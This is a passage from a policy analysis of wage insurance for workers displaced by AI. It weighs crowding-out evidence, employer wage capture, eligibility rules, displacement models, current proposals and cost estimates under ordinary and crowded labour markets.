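Davidson and Woodbury built such a model. In 1993 they estimated that job losses among workers who could not get the reemployment bonus cancelled 30 to 60 percent of the gain in jobs. In 1995 they simulated paying displaced workers half the gap between their old and new wages for two years. In the simulation, the payment shortened their unemployment by nearly two weeks and put 900 to 1,000 more of them in work for every 100,000 people in the labour force, but job losses among other workers offset almost all of that employment gain.

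Davidson and Woodbury gave three reasons not to reject the policy on this evidence. The losses were spread thinly over many people, those people also benefit from the economic changes that displaced the workers, and the result was quite sensitive to one of their assumptions. For the first two reasons, a government might accept heavy crowding out in order to share the burden of economic change more evenly, but it could not then expect the programme to pay for itself.

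Lise, Seitz and Smith (2003), in *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs*, extended this model to Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, the subsidy for people leaving welfare. They first checked the model against the trial, and it reproduced how fast people offered the subsidy left welfare for work, even though it used no data on those people. They then simulated offering the subsidy to everyone on welfare, letting wages, vacancies and other people's job searches respond.

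| | New Brunswick | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain per 1,000 workers, ignoring effects on others | $4.7 million | $2.2 million |
| Net gain per 1,000 workers, counting them | $0.5 million | −$1.1 million |
| Employment rate without the subsidy | 80.7% | 90.2% |
| Employment rate with it | 81.2% | 89.7% |

The gains are in Canadian dollars over five years and measure the benefit to society rather than to the government's budget. Whether a province showed a net gain or a net loss did not change when Lise and colleagues varied their main assumptions.

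The reversal in British Columbia probably overstates the risk for wage insurance. People had to spend a year on welfare before they could get the subsidy, so in the model some stayed on longer to qualify. People on unemployment insurance searched less hard, because once their benefits ran out they could go on welfare and qualify for the subsidy. Wage insurance has no such waiting period, and under RTAA a long search shortened the period of payments. The subsidy was also much larger than RTAA's. When Lise and colleagues reduced by a quarter the benchmark used to set the subsidy, the loss in British Columbia fell by almost half.

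### A trial that measured crowding out

A French trial measured crowding out directly. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a programme in which private agencies helped graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers divided 235 local employment areas into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly varied the share of eligible job seekers offered help, from none in one area to a quarter, half, three-quarters and all in the others.

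Comparing people in programme areas who were not offered help with similar people in areas without the programme shows how it affected those left out. The outcome measured was whether job seekers had found a fixed-term contract of at least six months, as 21 percent of the comparison group had.

| Effect on the chance of a lasting contract | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same area | +2.8 points | +5.1 points | +1.6 points |
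| Not offered help, compared with areas without the programme | −0.9 points | −3.9 points | +0.8 points |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the programme | +1.9 points | +1.2 points | +2.4 points |

Among men, about three-quarters of the apparent gain came from losses to men left out of the programme. Women showed no such losses, which surprised Crépon and colleagues. The researchers estimated that overall the programme created about two jobs for every one it took from someone else, a crowding-out rate of about 50 percent. In the journal version, Crépon et al. (2013) conclude that the gains were temporary and that the programme had very little net benefit.

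Crowding out was worse in weak labour markets, where men who were left out lost 5.5 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.7 points in stronger ones. It was also worse where the graduates competed mainly with other educated people. This matters for wage insurance because the layoffs that make it attractive also tend to produce weak local labour markets full of people with similar skills.

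The French programme gave people job-search help, while wage insurance also makes them willing to accept lower pay. An insured worker might take a job that would otherwise have stayed vacant, which harms no one. But if a former machinist takes a warehouse job at $32,000, the person who would otherwise have had it is probably poorer than the machinist and has no old wage to insure.

The table below applies different rates of crowding out to the American figures, assuming that each job someone else loses costs the government as much in tax and benefits as each job gained brings in.

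| Size of the effect on eligible workers | No crowding out | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | +$7,700 | +$4,500 | +$1,200 | −$2,000 |
| Half the estimate | +$2,300 | +$700 | −$1,000 | −$2,600 |
| 29% of the estimate | $0 | −$900 | −$1,900 | −$2,800 |

If the American estimate is right, the programme would pay for itself until crowding out reached 71 percent. If the true effect is half as large, the limit falls to 42 percent, which is below the French rate and within Davidson and Woodbury's range for bonuses. The government's losses would be somewhat smaller if the people crowded out could not claim benefits, but those people would be worse off.

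### How employers could keep part of the payment

Wage insurance also makes it easier for employers to offer lower wages. Suppose a worker used to earn $40,000 and would be offered $34,000 without wage insurance. The table shows her income under three offers, with a subsidy rate of 50 percent and no caps.

| Wage offered | Wage insurance per year | Worker's total | Employer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
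| $34,000 | $3,000 | $37,000 | $0 |
| $32,000 | $4,000 | $36,000 | $2,000 |
| $28,000 | $6,000 | $34,000 | $6,000 |

At a wage of $32,000, the worker is $2,000 better off than she would be without the programme, and the employer gains the other half of the $4,000 payment by paying her less. At $28,000, the employer gains the whole payment. The worker has only half the usual incentive to resist each wage cut, because the government replaces 50 cents of every dollar she loses.

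A wage cut from $34,000 to $32,000 would also lose the government money. Each year it would pay $1,000 more in wage insurance and collect about $540 less in tax from the worker, a loss of about $3,100 per recipient over two years. If 53 percent of eligible workers collected the insurance, the loss would be about $1,600 per eligible worker, before any tax on the employer's higher profit. That is about a fifth of the published saving of $7,700, but most of a saving of $2,300.

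Several things limit how far employers could lower pay. Another firm may still offer the worker $34,000. The payment ends after two years, and a worker left on $32,000 might then leave. The employer must also know or guess her old wage. Under RTAA, employers did not know which applicants were eligible, and the rule against returning to the old firm kept firms from laying people off and rehiring them for less. But under a national programme, an employer could assume that an applicant whose CV ended in a layoff was insured.

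In the simulation by Lise and colleagues, starting pay for people on the subsidy fell by about 5 percent in British Columbia but did not fall in New Brunswick, where employers were already paying them the minimum wage. The minimum wage limited how far employers could cut pay in both provinces. It would protect most displaced workers less, because a job at $34,000 pays about $16 an hour, well above the minimum wage in much of the United States. The Canadian figure is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the fall in pay under a wage insurance programme that employers know about.

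Japan's benefit for workers in their early sixties has a different weakness. It requires a pay cut of at least 25 percent, so an employer who keeps someone on past 60 and was planning to cut their pay by 20 percent has a reason to cut it by 25 percent, since the state will then cover part of the loss.

### Does it subsidise low-wage employers?

Some critics argue that any payment that tops up low wages lets bad employers fill jobs they would otherwise have to improve. The objection has some force, since drawing more people into low-paid work should make those jobs easier to fill and tend to lower pay for everyone who does them, including people without wage insurance.

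The risk that employers will cut pay because a subsidy covers part of the loss is greater with permanent subsidies. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, proposed one for all low-wage workers in *Wage Subsidy* (2025). The government would pay 80 percent of the gap between a worker's hourly wage and a target of $16. By EIG's figures, someone earning $12 an hour would end up with $15.20 and someone earning $8 with $14.40. An employer who could cut pay from $12 to $8 would therefore save $4 an hour, while the worker would lose only 80 cents. Under wage insurance that covers 50 percent of lost wages, the worker would lose $2.

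Wage insurance also follows the worker and stops after two years, so a firm cannot build its business on it as it could on a permanent subsidy. For this reason, Dynan and colleagues count the limits on time and amount among the policy's strengths. As far as the data can show, workers eligible for RTAA did not start on lower pay or join firms that typically paid less. This is good evidence against the complaint as it applied to RTAA, but only a weak guide to a programme large enough for employers to plan around.

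The subsidy rate matters more here than the length of payment. A rate of 75 percent, as in Canada's trial, would replace more of a worker's loss, but she would then bear only 25 cents of each dollar an employer cut from her wage. A government worried that employers would cut wages could keep the rate at 50 percent and raise the benefit cap instead, which would help people with large losses. The cap also discourages wage cuts, because a worker who has reached it bears the whole of any further cut.

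### Who should be covered, and who should pay

Dynan and colleagues point out a fairness problem. Two people may do the same job for the same $32,000, but only the one who used to earn more receives a payment. They suggest that a tax on workers would address this, since everyone would be paying for cover against a loss they might suffer. Split among roughly 160 million employed Americans, $3.4 billion a year would cost about $21 each, and cover for everyone displaced would cost about $48 each. A government could also fund the programme from general taxes or taxes on higher earners.

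Covering only workers who lost their jobs for one reason would cost less than covering everyone, but officials would have to establish the cause of each layoff, and people who had lost just as much for another reason would get nothing. Dynan and colleagues warn that covering everyone could have undesirable effects on incentives in occupations that are doing well. They suggest a middle course that would cover people who lose their jobs through large structural changes, with mass layoffs, shrinking occupations and large losses of earnings as possible evidence of such changes.

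Each of these tests would affect crowding out as well as cost. A programme limited to mass layoffs would concentrate insured people where jobs are scarcest, while one based on large earnings losses would spread them across the country. The French results suggest the second programme would take fewer jobs from other people, even if it covered the same number of workers.

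## Whether it can handle fast displacement by AI

Wage insurance on RTAA's terms helps only people who had a steady job, can find another that pays less, and can show that they qualify. If AI displaced millions of people within a few years, many of them might fail one of these tests. Displacement on that scale has not happened yet. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement in the United States. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, writes that job cuts linked to AI have mostly been in the technology industry. The evidence on fast displacement therefore comes from economic models, a few occupations that AI reached early, and the history of aid for workers displaced by trade.

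### Whether there are lower-paid jobs to move into

Employment in call centres has fallen as AI chatbots have spread. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in October 2026 that the industry employed 5.3 percent fewer people worldwide than at its peak in December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices. These jobs usually paid less, so wage insurance suits the workers who took them.

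Many of these new jobs involve the same kinds of task as call-centre work, so AI could displace some of the same people again. A formula based on the wage from the job just lost would then cover only the latest fall in pay. Suppose a worker goes from $40,000 to $32,000 and, after a second layoff, to $26,000. Insurance that replaces half the loss would pay her $3,000 a year under this formula, but $7,000 if it counted both falls. A programme for workers displaced by AI could cover both falls by basing payments on the first wage for several years.

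The number of jobs available to each displaced worker also depends on how many people need one at once. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI eventually takes over a fixed share of work and only the speed varies. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. At the peak of the slower path, 2.625 percent of the workforce loses work each year. The peak rises in proportion to speed, so on the faster path it would be about 8.75 percent. Among roughly 160 million employed Americans, those rates would mean 4.2 million and 14 million people a year. By comparison, about 2.5 million a year lost jobs through displacement of every kind between 2023 and 2025.

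Displaced workers in the model need retraining, and the system can handle only so many at a time:

people who finish per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Z is the most people the system can retrain in a year, U is the number of people in the system, and ρ is the rate at which they would finish if nobody had to queue. The table shows what happens if Z is 4 million and retraining would take a year on average without a queue.

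| People in the system | People who finish per year | Rate per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.88 million | 88% |
| 4 million | 2.5 million | 63% |
| 12 million | 3.8 million | 32% |

As the wait lengthens, more people give up and turn to disability benefits or early retirement. Levy Yeyati set the model so that 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slower path, to match data on displaced Americans. On the faster path the share rises to 26 percent. People who finish retraining also arrive in larger waves, which lowers pay in the jobs they enter. How far pay falls depends on σ, which measures how easily employers in those jobs absorb more staff. If σ were 2, a 10 percent larger workforce would lower pay by about 5 percent.

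These results depend on how much retraining capacity the economy has. Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets it equal to peak displacement on the slower path, and a government that expanded training early could do better. The model also leaves out wage insurance, but the way it treats decisions about work suggests how much the payment could do. In the model, people stay in the labour force if the work they expect to find is worth enough over the rest of their careers. For a 50-year-old who can expect $32,000 a year until 65, or $480,000 in all, a total payment of $8,000 adds less than 2 percent, which is unlikely to persuade many people who would otherwise leave the labour force.

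Wage insurance might help by leading some people to take a lower-paid job without retraining, which would shorten the queue for everyone else. Levy Yeyati estimates that at the peak of the slower path, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the system 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. These estimates assume that pay stays fixed in the jobs these workers move into. Wage insurance would send people into those jobs sooner, so lower pay and crowding out would offset part of the gain.

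Workers could also adjust by changing occupations. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) estimates how much of a wage loss they can recover this way. Fan had the language model GPT-4o assess 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations, and it classed about 6,000 as tasks AI could do. These tasks cluster in occupations that need similar cognitive skills, so if AI takes over a bookkeeper's work, many of the jobs she could do next are also exposed to AI.

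In Fan's long-run estimate, workers recover about 20 percent of their wage losses by changing occupation. In a second version of the model, which follows workers over time, they recover about half of their losses when a technology spreads gradually, as earlier automation did, but only about a third if AI spreads as widely by 2030. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models can do more, so fewer safe occupations may remain than Fan assumed.

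Suppose AI lowers the value of a worker's skills by $15,000 a year. If she recovers half by moving, she still loses $7,500, and wage insurance at 50 percent pays $3,750. If faster adoption means she recovers only a third, she loses $10,000 and the insurance pays $5,000. The cost per recipient would rise by a third, and she would still be left with a larger loss. This is only a rough guide, because Fan estimates how pay changes across whole occupations, not what happens to individuals after a layoff.

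### People who never had a job to lose

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Economists disagree about the cause. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, points out that such declines began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before companies had worked out how to use it commercially, so other economic conditions may explain them.

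Wage insurance would not help these young people, whichever side is right. The payment is based on a worker's old wage, and someone who has never been hired doesn't have one. RTAA's minimum age of 50 would also have excluded them, as would a rule like Canada's, which required three years in the last job.

Slow automation may do most of its harm by reducing hiring. Dynan and colleagues explain that if demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers retire and new ones enter other fields, so employers lay off fewer people. In their most severe scenario, the number of people in work is 6 percent lower after three decades, which is about 9.6 million jobs at today's employment, or 320,000 a year. Firms could cut many of those jobs by not replacing people who leave. Wage insurance suits faster automation, when firms lay off experienced staff, as long as other employers are still hiring.

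A programme built on unemployment insurance would leave out the same groups. Equitable Growth notes that claimants generally need about a year of sufficient earnings, which excludes many graduates and part-time workers. It adds that freelancers are usually not covered because no employer pays unemployment tax for them.

A government could replace the old wage with a benchmark, as Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project did for people leaving welfare. If the benchmark for new graduates were $50,000, one who took a job at $36,000 would receive half the gap, $7,000 a year. But the payment would go to everyone who started on low pay, including people whose prospects AI had not affected, and employers could lower starting salaries because the subsidy would make up much of the difference. For a severe downturn, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, instead suggests monthly payments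 to new entrants who have searched for some time without finding work, which would do more for people with no job.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

A programme only for workers displaced by AI would need someone to establish the cause of each layoff. Suppose an insurance company lays off 25 of its 50 claims processors, 15 because new software has removed the need for them, five because their jobs are moving abroad, and five because the company has lost customers. An investigator would have to decide which of the 25 lost their jobs to AI. A translation agency that never bought AI might also close because its clients now use it themselves.

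TAA faced an easier version of this problem, since import figures give some sign of foreign competition. Leibenluft (2026) describes TAA's approval record in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. In the first six years after Congress created the program in 1962, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, partly because the law's test of cause was so strict. Congress loosened the test in 1974. The approval rate reached 81 percent in 1980, then fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, when the Reagan administration took a harder line. A worker's chance of getting help therefore depended on the year, as well as on why she had lost her job and how lenient the investigator was.

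TAA also did not reach most of the workers it was meant to help. Leibenluft cites an estimate by the economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson that competition from China eliminated up to 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006.

Employers' explanations for layoffs would be a poor substitute for an investigation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites news reports that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025 and that AI was a main driver in more than half of the cases. Equitable Growth observes that employers blame AI for layoffs whether or not the evidence supports the claim. If blaming AI entitled departing staff to a payment, employers could help them at no cost to themselves, but a tax on automation would give employers a reason to name another cause.

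Listing threatened occupations in advance would avoid judging individual layoffs, but forecasts of this kind have a poor record. The Argument gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist because AI would take over the work. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to a group that did not need it.

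### Covering one cause or every cause

Several proposals have nevertheless kept TAA's approach. Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021) urged Congress to turn it into a Trade and Technology Adjustment Assistance programme that would also cover workers displaced by AI and robotics. The Century Foundation saw TAA as a ready-made model for job loss caused by technology, because it already combined retraining, income support and wage insurance. Extending TAA would have saved time while it was open to new workers, but it closed to them in 2022, so the government would now have to revive it first.

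The best argument for singling out one cause is political. People who lose a job to a change that enriches others may resent it more than an ordinary layoff, and compensation might ease that resentment. Leibenluft reviews trade research that gives this some support. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did, and that the effect was larger where officials had denied more applications for TAA. Kim and Pelc found that counties where more TAA petitions succeeded went on to make fewer requests for tariffs. These studies concern trade, and voters may see job losses to AI differently.

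The argument for covering displaced workers whatever the cause is partly about fairness. Leibenluft calls it perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. He favours a higher floor of support for all displaced workers, plus an extra payment for those unusually harmed by a new kind of shock. Dynan and colleagues add that because AI reaches across the whole economy, its effects could be especially hard to separate from those of other forces.

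Wage insurance has less need than training or extended benefits for a test of why a worker lost a job, because the payment already depends on the size of the pay cut. Someone who finds a similar job at similar pay receives little or nothing, whatever the reason for the layoff. The case for covering all displaced workers is therefore stronger for wage insurance than for most aid. A government that wanted to do more for workers displaced by AI could pay for longer in occupations where employment is falling nationally. Officials could apply that test on the day of the layoff using published statistics, and workers would not have to prove why their employer let them go. The test would sometimes extend payments to people whom AI had not displaced.

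### What current proposals would pay

Robert Litan, who first proposed wage insurance in the 1980s, published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* in October 2026, with cost estimates for covering workers affected by AI. During the debate over offshoring in the 2000s, Brainard, Litan and Warren proposed in *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* to cover all permanently displaced full-time workers who took lower-paid jobs. They estimated the cost at $25 a year for each American worker. Prices have risen by more than half since then.

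Litan's 2015 article *Wage insurance* suggested a limit of $200 a week. A worker whose pay fell from $800 to $400 a week would get the full $200, for a weekly income of $600. The payments would total $20,800 over two years, about twice RTAA's benefit cap.

The think tank Third Way also proposes a federal scheme, which would pay workers above a certain age who take a lower-paid job because of AI. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) gives the example of a 56-year-old displaced by automation. Horwitz and Moller would fund the scheme, along with training and better unemployment insurance, by taxing capital gains and dividends more like wages, which they expect to raise about $40 billion a year. They do not set an age, a subsidy rate or a cap, or explain how a worker would prove that AI was the cause.

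In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that combines wage insurance with longer unemployment benefits and retraining for displaced workers. If joblessness became large and lasting, Marinescu would put less weight on insurance and more on a guaranteed income.

Anthropic also ties its recommendations to the severity of the disruption. At about 5 percent unemployment, it supports capped, temporary wage insurance, though it acknowledges that the Canadian and German results are less encouraging than the American ones. At about 10 percent, it prioritises longer unemployment benefits. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would raise the wage insurance cap and extend the payments.

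That last step conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's other argument that when displacement lasts for years, benefits should move towards a common floor and stop following people's old wages. Wage insurance is designed to follow the old wage. If two people now earn $30,000, the one who used to earn $90,000 would get three times as much as the one who used to earn $50,000 at the same subsidy rate. Higher caps and longer payments would widen that difference.

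Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Democrats introduced in October 2026, includes a programme called Transition Wages that would support people displaced by technological change for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain. Blake also cites a report that income support during retraining could last up to two years. Despite its name, the programme is not wage insurance as Blake describes it, since the account mentions no payment to people who have taken a lower-paid job. The bill would also extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, and create an allowance for job seekers outside the ordinary system. A separate proposal would tax data centres. Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate.

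| Proposal | Who would qualify | Subsidy rate | Limits | Cost or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainard and colleagues | Permanently displaced full-time workers | 50% | $10,000 a year for two years | About $3.5 billion a year |
| Horwitz and Moller | Workers above a certain age with lower pay because of AI | Part of the gap | Temporary | Taxes on investment income |
| Anthropic | Displaced workers in lower-paid jobs | Not set | Capped and temporary, looser in a severe crisis | Government |
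| Wyden's bill | Workers displaced by technology, while retraining | No wage top-up | Up to 26 additional weeks | Separate tax proposal on data centres |

Horwitz and Moller and Anthropic both leave out most of the numbers that decide what a worker would receive.

### What one million and five million displaced workers would cost

To fill in missing numbers, the estimates below assume that half of the displaced workers used to earn $50,000 and half $90,000, since AI affects office jobs as well as lower-paid ones. They also assume that the programme covers all ages and pays 50 percent of the gap between old and new wages for two years, and that everyone due a payment collects it.

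In the first case, the labour market resembles that of 2023–2025. Eighty percent of displaced workers find a job, the same share as among workers just under 50 in the American study. Of those who find one, 49 percent take no pay cut, 24 percent take a small cut (10 percent) and 27 percent take a large one (30 percent). These shares match the latest American survey.

The second case is a crowded labour market. The share of workers who find a job falls by 18 points to 62 percent, matching the rise in permanent exit in Levy Yeyati's model. Three-quarters of those who find one take a pay cut, 35 percent a small one and 40 percent a large one. The small cut is 13 percent of pay and the large one is 40 percent. Both are about a third bigger than in the first case, in line with Fan's estimates for fast adoption.

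| Rules | One million displaced, ordinary market | Five million, ordinary market | One million, crowded market | Five million, crowded market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA's $10,000 cap and $50,000 earnings limit | $1.6 billion | $7.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $9.7 billion |
| RTAA's cap, no earnings limit | $3.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $4.3 billion | $21.4 billion |
| No cap or limit | $5.9 billion | $29.4 billion | $8.9 billion | $44.6 billion |

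Each figure is the total paid to one group of displaced workers over two years, excluding administrative costs. If the same number of workers lost their jobs every year, it would also be the yearly cost once the programme was fully running.

The old rules would keep the programme cheap mainly by excluding people. A worker who used to earn $90,000 would receive nothing even after a 40 percent pay cut, because the new salary of $54,000 would still be above the earnings limit. In the crowded market, the old rules would replace only about 11 percent of the pay that people lost by moving to lower-paid jobs, compared with 50 percent if there were no limits. Dropping the earnings limit but keeping the cap would include higher earners and roughly double the cost.

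The largest figure, $44.6 billion, is slightly more than Horwitz and Moller expect to raise from investment income each year, and they want that money to pay for other programmes too. The $44.6 billion comes to about $280 for each of the 160 million employed Americans. Private money could cover little of this cost. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, launched a $500 million fund for workers in transition in 2026, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. If all of it went on wage insurance without limits, it would cover about 56,000 displaced workers in the crowded market.

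These estimates are probably too high for the crowded market. Many people would search for more than 26 weeks, which would leave them less time to collect payments under RTAA's rules. If the average recipient collected for 78 weeks instead of 104, the cost without limits would fall by a quarter, to about $33 billion. If only 70 percent of the people due a payment collected it, as in Canada, every figure in the table would fall by 30 percent.

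Savings elsewhere could offset some or all of the cost. Hyman and colleagues estimated that the government saved $10,818 for each eligible worker. The most expensive case costs about $8,900 per displaced worker, so the programme would pay for itself if those savings held. At half the estimated savings, the government would lose about $3,500 per worker, or $17.5 billion for five million. Halving the estimate is reasonable when five million people are competing for the same jobs, because the French trial found that crowding out was worst in weak labour markets.

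None of the rules in the table would help people who found no job. Of 5 million displaced workers, that would be 1 million in the ordinary market and 1.9 million in the crowded one.

### The critics' case

That last group is the main reason some critics want to repair unemployment insurance first. An article in The Argument argues that the existing system already operates in every state, covers all industries and needs no forecast of which jobs AI will affect. It says, "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026, recommends larger and longer unemployment benefits with broader eligibility. It warns that a separate programme for AI would raise difficult questions about who qualifies and would depend on Congress to renew it. TAA's closure in 2022 shows that Congress may not renew such a programme.

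The current unemployment insurance system needs repair. Equitable Growth reports that benefits last at most 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina, and that Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. In 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified did not apply. Anthropic says that pandemic claims overwhelmed many states' computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

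Wage insurance would rely on the same state agencies as unemployment insurance. RTAA added about 2,300 recipients a year. In the crowded market, five million displaced workers would produce about 2.3 million recipients, a thousand times as many, and the agencies would have to check each one's wages every month. People who never claim unemployment benefits would also miss any notice about wage insurance sent through the claims process. Better claims systems and wider coverage for unemployment insurance should therefore come before wage insurance. That does not mean unemployment insurance is enough, because it still ends when a person takes a full-time job at lower pay.

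Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that past programmes did little for workers in transition and raised costs for society, and that expanding them could idle millions of people. They want labour to move quickly to more productive uses. Some evidence supports their view of TAA. According to Leibenluft, the Department of Labor's 2012 evaluation put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, largely because people spent so long out of work in training. But Hyman's later research found that workers who went through TAA's retraining earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

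The objection about idleness does not apply well to wage insurance, which pays only people who have gone back to work. In the American and Canadian studies, offering it raised employment. Solon and Gramm's concern about productive uses applies better, since the payment can draw a skilled worker into a job that wastes her skills, although the American study found no sign of lasting harm to pay.

Other critics think compensation leaves the real problem untouched. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model firms that replace workers with AI and lose customers as a result, because displaced workers spend less. A firm keeps the whole saving from automating but shares the loss of sales with its rivals, so all of them automate more than is good for them as a group. The sales lost for each automated job are:

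loss = λ × (1 − η) × w

w is the worker's old wage, η is the share of it that new work or government payments replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on what these firms sell. Take a worker who went from $40,000 to $32,000, and suppose λ is one half. The firms lose $4,000 a year in sales. Wage insurance of $4,000 a year would raise η from 80 to 90 percent and halve the loss to $2,000. If she found no job and had no other income, the loss would be $20,000 and wage insurance would not change it.

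Excess automation in the model is proportional to this loss, so wage insurance would reduce it while the payments lasted but would not eliminate it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining also reduces excess automation without eliminating it, and that a universal basic income does not reduce the incentive to automate at all. In their model, only a tax on each automated task eliminates the excess. The result assumes that owners spend little of their extra profit on the same goods, and the model is theoretical and does not estimate how large the effect is today.

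Slowing adoption would ease the queues in Levy Yeyati's model. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path justifies workers' losses only if full adoption raises productivity by at least 7.2 percent, which some AI forecasts easily exceed. Anthropic says it would support regulating the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent and the rules applied to every firm. Wage insurance is compatible with such measures, but a government that relied on it alone would leave the speed of the change to employers.

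Unions once called TAA "burial insurance", meaning a small payment instead of protection for their jobs. Leibenluft warns that politicians used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. Wage insurance could give them the same excuse on AI, particularly if it is capped at $10,000.

### Where the design works, strains and fails

Wage insurance is most likely to work if displacement stays close to its present scale, perhaps one or two million more people a year, and unemployment stays near 5 percent. Most displaced workers would also need to be experienced and able to find jobs at 70 to 90 percent of their old pay. The programme would have to cover workers displaced for any reason and have higher limits than RTAA's, or it would miss most of the office workers whom AI is likely to affect.

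Wage insurance would work less well if several million additional people lost their jobs each year. Searches would lengthen, pay in the remaining jobs would fall, and each worker whom the payment helped into a job would be more likely to displace someone else. Longer searches would also leave workers less time to collect payments, because RTAA's two years started when unemployment insurance ran out. A worker who found a job after a year would collect for 78 weeks in a state with 26 weeks of unemployment benefits but only 64 weeks in Florida. A programme could guard against this by automatically extending unemployment benefits in a downturn and starting the two years later. It could also pay for longer. Both changes would add to the cost while the savings from faster re-employment were shrinking.

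Wage insurance would fail as the main response if AI mainly stopped firms from hiring young people, or if it took over so many kinds of work that displaced people could not find even poorly paid jobs. Wage insurance is based on the difference between a worker's old and new wages, and the young people would have no old wage while the displaced workers would have no new one. The money would do more good as unemployment benefits, an allowance for people entering the workforce or, if the shortage of jobs lasted, a guaranteed income.

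The share of displaced workers who are working again would be a better guide than the unemployment rate to which of these situations a country is in, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking. That share was about 66 percent for longer-tenured Americans in January 2026, but the government surveys them only every two years, and on Levy Yeyati's faster path half of the transition could happen within the span of two or three surveys. State agencies could track the share every quarter by matching benefit claims with the earnings reports that employers already file.
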